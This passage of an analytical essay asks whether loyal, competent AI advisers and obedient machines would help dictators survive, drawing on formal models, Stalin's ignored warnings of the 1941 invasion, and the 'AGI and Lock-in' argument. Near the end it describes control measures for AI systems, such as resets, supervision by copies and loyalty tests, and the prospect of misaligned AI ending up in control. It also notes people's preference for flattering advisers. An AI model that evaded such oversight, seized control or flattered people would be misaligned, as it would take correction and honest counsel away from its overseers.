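| 0.95 | 10.9% | 1.5% | 32% |
| 0.90 | 7.5% | 3.0% | 34% |
| 0.85 | 6.5% | 4.5% | 36% |
| 0.80 | 6.8% | 6.0% | 38% |

When advisers are loyal, the flawless adviser is the safest choice, though he was the most dangerous when a rival could offer bribes. If S is what the ruler loses by falling and C is the cost of the safe policy, each unit of extra competence is worth qS + (1 − 2q)C to the ruler. This is always positive because the model assumes that qS is greater than C. The ruler therefore picks the most competent adviser available, whatever the stakes.

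An adviser who is both able and loyal would break the link between repression and bad advice. A ruler who has executed his rivals, and expects to be executed if he loses, would want the same adviser as a ruler who has spared them. Egorov and Sonin predict that dictators who last long enough to see their power wane will replace competent subordinates with loyal ones and so undo the successes of their early years. They would have no reason to replace an adviser who was both.

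The fourth premise is therefore false in the model. The first would fail too, because a ruler with this adviser need not make worse errors than a leader whom a council can overrule. If the adviser is wrong one time in a hundred, the ruler's chance of falling is 0.3% per challenge. With one challenge a year and no deaths from old age, half of such rulers would last at least 231 years, compared with about ten years for rulers with the 0.85 adviser whom rivals can bribe.

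The model omits the calibration dilemma, which would make a real adviser less reliable. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect rulers who rely on AI to swing between tightening the threshold for action and abruptly loosening it, which they call "threshold whiplash". A ruler with a lot to lose could tolerate more false alarms, so the dilemma makes the adviser less useful but not useless.

### The engineer's price

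A rival can try to win over the people who train, update and run the machine. An engineer who sees its warnings before the ruler does is, in the model's terms, an extremely competent adviser.

Suppose the machine is right 99% of the time and a single engineer controls it, with the same wage, punishment and range of offers as in the earlier example. The engineer then betrays the ruler for any reward above about 0.62, and an offer that large comes 54% of the time. The ruler's chance of falling is about 16%, more than twice as high as with a human adviser of competence 0.85.

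Dividing control of the warnings helps. If three engineers had to cooperate to alter a warning, and the rival's offers to them were unrelated, all three would be tempted about 16% of the time, and the ruler's chance of falling would be about 5%. The chance would be even lower in practice, because each engineer would want more money to join a plot that the others might refuse. But engineers who work together may talk to one another, and a rival who can reach one may be able to reach them all.

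A ruler can also check a machine in ways he cannot check a minister, for instance by comparing the running program with a sealed copy. But few dictatorships can build advanced AI themselves. A ruler who rents it from a foreign company depends on people his police cannot punish and whose government may want him gone.

### The warnings Stalin rejected

In the model, the ruler knows exactly how competent the adviser is and always follows the advice. Stalin did neither in the months before Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Steury (2006), reviewing David Murphy's book *What Stalin Knew*, cites a count of 87 separate, credible warnings that Stalin received in 1940 and 1941.

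One of the last warnings came from Berlin. Pavel Fitin, who ran Soviet foreign intelligence, recalled in a memoir, part of which appears in Espionage History Archive's *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015), that a message on 16 June gave the date of the attack as 22 June. Stalin summoned him the next day. In the interview *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, the historian Kirill Anderson describes an obscene note that Stalin wrote on a report of this kind, calling the agent a "disinformer". Fitin and Anderson both remember a report that named the date, but the text that Russian archivists later published contains only a warning that the attack could come at any time.

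Part of the problem was the kind of adviser Egorov and Sonin describe. Ivan Proskurov, who ran military intelligence until July 1940, insisted on telling Stalin the truth. Stalin fired him, and the secret police shot him in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, dismissed warnings of an invasion as British or German disinformation and prospered. According to HistoryNet, subordinates withheld some intelligence from Stalin and altered other reports to fit his beliefs. An adviser with no career to protect would have removed these distortions. But Stalin received Fitin's warning and still rejected it.

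Stalin had reasons to doubt the warnings. Anderson points out that they gave many different dates, and that some Soviet intelligence reports called them a British provocation. The British did want Germany to have another enemy. According to *Review Grand Delusion* (2013), the historian Gabriel Gorodetsky adds that Britain had refused to commit to a defence pact, supported Finland against the Soviet Union and planned to bomb the oil fields at Baku. Gorodetsky concludes that Stalin thought the German build-up was only meant to put pressure on him. Stalin was also sure that Hitler would not make the mistake for which Orwell later mocked the German leaders, turning east before he had dealt with Britain.

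A ruler who suspects a conspiracy may treat any number of warnings as one. Suppose Stalin thought an attack in June was 10% likely, and each report was three times as likely to reach him if an attack was coming as if it was not. One report should raise his estimate to 25%, and five independent reports should raise it to 96%. But if he believed that a single British plot lay behind all the reports, he would count five of them, or even all 87, as one. Steury notes that once Stalin was convinced of a conspiracy, any hint of an ulterior motive confirmed it for him.

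A good AI adviser could have challenged this belief by showing that the railway counts in Poland and a source inside the German air force did not depend on London. It could also have explained that the early warnings gave the wrong dates because Hitler had postponed the attack from May. But Stalin suspected his own spies, and he would probably also have suspected that someone had tampered with the AI. If he had trusted a 99% accurate adviser no more than a coin toss, its advice would have changed nothing.

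Stalin also feared that mobilising could start the war he wanted to delay, whereas in the model the safe policy always works. He even let German aircraft photograph Soviet territory to avoid giving Hitler an excuse to attack. To change his mind, an adviser would have had to persuade him both that the attack was coming and that nothing he did could prevent it.

Stalin at least had an interest in hearing that his country was in danger. Mao took Peng Dehuai's letter at Lushan as an attack on himself, and a machine with no rank or following might have seemed less threatening than a marshal. But a ruler who dislikes what a machine tells him can replace it with a more agreeable one, the kind that people in the experiments on flattery preferred.

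### Costs the ruler accepts

A ruler can also want a result so much that better information would not change the decision. On 4 June 1942, according to the German broadcaster DW, Hitler visited the Finnish commander, Carl Gustav Mannerheim, nearly a year after invading the Soviet Union. In a secretly recorded part of their conversation, Hitler admitted that he had badly underestimated Soviet strength and said he would not have believed that a country could have 35,000 tanks. As Steury quotes him, knowing this would have made the choice harder, but he would have decided "to invade anyhow".

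This is weak evidence about what Hitler would have done, since he was defending himself to an ally whose army he needed. But a ruler could hold the attitude he described. The ruler in the earlier example, who fights whenever his chance of winning is above one in six, would still fight if a better adviser lowered his estimate from 90% to 30%.

The same is true of many policies that starve people, such as Kim Jong Il's apparent preference for fighter aircraft over food imports. A loyal adviser might make such a policy easier to carry out by estimating which districts could go hungry without a revolt and how much grain the garrisons needed. The adviser would be more useful in preventing disasters that threaten the ruler than those that harm only his subjects. A country could therefore keep suffering policy disasters even after the kind that brings down tyrants had disappeared.

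### Orders that nobody softens

Rulers also depend on people to carry out their decisions, and those people sometimes refuse. On 19 March 1945, with Allied armies across the Rhine, Hitler ordered the destruction of everything in Germany that the enemy might use, including transport, communications, factories and supplies. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, had argued in writing that the German people would need these things to survive. By Speer's account, Hitler replied that if the war was lost, the people were lost too, and that they had proved the weaker nation.

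Speer travelled around the collapsing front and urged generals, regional party leaders and factory managers not to comply. On 30 March he persuaded Hitler to put his ministry in charge of the demolitions and let it disable factories instead of destroying them. German troops still blew up many bridges, but most of the industry that had survived the bombing was standing at the end of the war.

Much of this story comes from Speer, who told it while on trial for his life at Nuremberg. He had kept the war going with forced labour and deserves less credit than he claimed. Factory owners wanted to keep their factories, many local officials were already ignoring orders from Berlin, and the Allies advanced too fast for thorough demolition. Whoever deserves the credit, all of this was friction that hindered the order. A system of obedient machines with control of the power stations could have carried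 it out within hours, and Speer would not have had eleven days to get it changed.

If a ruler has obedient machines and an able, loyal adviser, his disasters could kill more people or fewer, depending on how many of them come from mistakes. Suppose he gives ten ruinous orders, each of which would kill 100,000 people if officials carried it out fully, and officials quietly prevent half of the harm. The orders then kill 500,000 people. If machines instead obeyed him completely, and the adviser talked him out of every order based on a mistake, each remaining order would kill 100,000 people, twice as many as under the officials. The total would fall to 400,000 if six of the ten orders were mistakes, but rise to 600,000 if only four were.

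Subordinates can also make a bad order worse. In 1959 Alexei Larionov, the party leader of the Soviet region of Ryazan, promised Nikita Khrushchev that the region would triple its meat deliveries in a year. Officials kept the promise by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock and buying meat from neighbouring regions. Production collapsed the next year, and Larionov killed himself. Machines that could not be promoted would not make such promises unless somebody had trained them to chase targets. Complete obedience would have made Hitler's demolition order more destructive, but it might have limited the damage in Ryazan and in the Chinese counties that boasted of record harvests.

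For now, rulers still rely on people to enforce their orders. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that a regime that sees a protest must still stop it, and that its henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey. This reliance also limits which disasters a ruler can survive, since even Mao and Kim Jong Il had to keep their soldiers fed.

A ruler whose police, soldiers and workers were machines would need to feed far fewer people. A famine would not empty the barracks or stop the factories, so it would be less likely to end his rule. In the earlier illustration, cutting the share of disasters that end the rule from 30% to 6% lowered the yearly risk of losing power this way from 1.5% to 0.3%. A failed power grid or a shortage of chips could still disable his forces, and a foreign army could still invade. He would therefore still have reason to protect the machines, but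 the deaths of his subjects would no longer matter much to his decisions.

### Whether safety makes a ruler wiser

Once an adviser's loyalty is certain, the ruler gets the best advice whether he feels safe or not. Some people hope that a completely safe ruler would be a better one, since he could be generous and would have no reason to fear clever ministers or punish bad news. Egorov and Sonin's second proposition, that rulers with less to lose choose abler advisers, gives this some support, but it depends on advisers being open to bribes.

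The same equations suggest that a ruler with such an adviser might become more violent. Rulers in the model show mercy only because they may one day lose themselves. With a flawless and loyal adviser, a ruler never loses, but executing rivals still gives him quiet periods when he need not pay for precautions, so he executes every one of them. The model leaves out conscience, boredom and the wish to be admired, any of which might restrain a real ruler, but it does not support the idea that safety alone produces mercy.

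A ruler may also fail to notice that he is safe. By 1952 Stalin had won the war and outlasted every rival. That November the police arrested his physician, Vladimir Vinogradov, and other prominent doctors soon faced the false charge of plotting to murder Soviet leaders. When Stalin had a stroke the following March, several of the doctors best placed to treat him were in prison. An adviser might have told him the plot was imaginary, but Stalin had the case built because he wanted to believe in it.

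A second possibility is that a well-advised ruler attempts more. Steury writes that the Germans who planned the invasion of 1941 suffered from "victory disease", overestimating themselves after their earlier successes. Good advice could produce a long run of successes and so encourage larger gambles.

Suppose a ruler is considering ten wars. He would win five and lose five, but he cannot tell which, so each looks like an even bet. A cautious ruler who needs a two-in-three chance of winning fights none of them, while a reckless one who needs only a one-in-six chance fights all ten and loses five. With a perfect adviser, both fight only the five wars they would win. The adviser makes the cautious ruler more aggressive and the reckless one less so.

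For the self-destruction argument, how often well-advised rulers fail matters more than whether they are more ambitious, because ambition threatens a tyrant only if some of his attempts fail. A ruler could cancel out the benefit of good advice by taking on harder projects or more of them. If an adviser made each gamble a fifth as dangerous and the ruler took five times as many, his overall risk would stay about the same. Hitler seems to have been that kind of ruler after the fall of France. But many dictators have settled down to enjoy what they had, and only a few need to do so for some tyrannies to last.

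### Holding a regime's goals still

Even a ruler who never blunders will die, and his successors may want something else. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AI could remove this limit too. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They claim that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They say little about how likely this is.

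They first argue that an institution could store its goals in AI minds that understand them in detail and could judge new cases, whereas founders of past regimes left written instructions that later generations reinterpreted. Keeping several copies would protect the goals from damage. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of corruption, and the errors are independent, a majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time and a majority of five about once in 100,000.

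A working AI can change its mind as it learns, even if its original is stored accurately. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting systems often to a well-tested state and having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original, brief each one differently, and compare their conclusions. It could also test loyalty by simulating crises that give systems a chance to rebel. If some argument kept changing the systems' values, the institution could forbid them to consider it and, in the extreme case, halt philosophy and technology altogether.

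They then explain why past governments fell and why those causes might not apply. A world government would face no foreign intervention. AI systems do not age, although this may matter little, since Sandberg estimates that the average dictator would last only four years longer without ageing. A regime whose soldiers and officials are loyal AI systems cannot lose their support in a coup. A dominant regime could also watch everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that computing power roughly equal to a human brain's rented for about $10 an hour in 2022, or nearly $88,000 a year to watch one person constantly. The price of computing has historically fallen 6-fold to 300-fold a decade, so ten years later the same surveillance might cost $300 to $15,000 a year.

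Misrule is not on their list of causes, which they do not claim is complete. A lost war would count as foreign intervention and a hunger revolt as internal rebellion, but they do not ask what happens when the institution itself makes a terrible decision. They settle much of that question by defining an aligned system as one that is at least as good at achieving its goal as an exceptionally competent and highly motivated human, and whose failures are accidents, never sabotage. In effect, they assume the able and loyal adviser of the thought experiment and have it run the whole government.

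Finnveden and colleagues argue that the institution could withstand the remaining accidents because it keeps copies of everything it needs in many places and faces no rival strong enough to exploit a mistake. This protects well against an earthquake or a failed harvest, but less well against a mistake that every copy makes at once, because a majority vote corrects only errors that the copies do not share. Finnveden and colleagues mention a similar worry, that a cyberattack might cause worldwide damage in a centralised world that it could not cause in a divided one.

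The argument also requires the institution to have uncontested military and economic dominance. It applies to the world government that Caplan fears, but does not show that a dictator with powerful neighbours could last. It also does little to show that a regime would last with its ruler still in charge. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution can be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. If a tyrant keeps the right to overrule the machines, his delusions and sudden enthusiasms can still lead the regime astray. If he gives up that right, the regime may outlast him, but he has accepted the kind of constraint that personalist rulers try to escape.

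He would also be relying on a technique that does not yet exist. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. They expect the version needed here to be easier than the general one, because a dominant institution could use slow and wasteful methods, and they think it can be solved with enough time. They also expect that if developers deploy AGI widely before solving alignment, AI systems with unintended goals will end up in control. A tyrant who handed his army to such a system would destroy himself, as the self-destruction argument predicts, but this would not free anybody.
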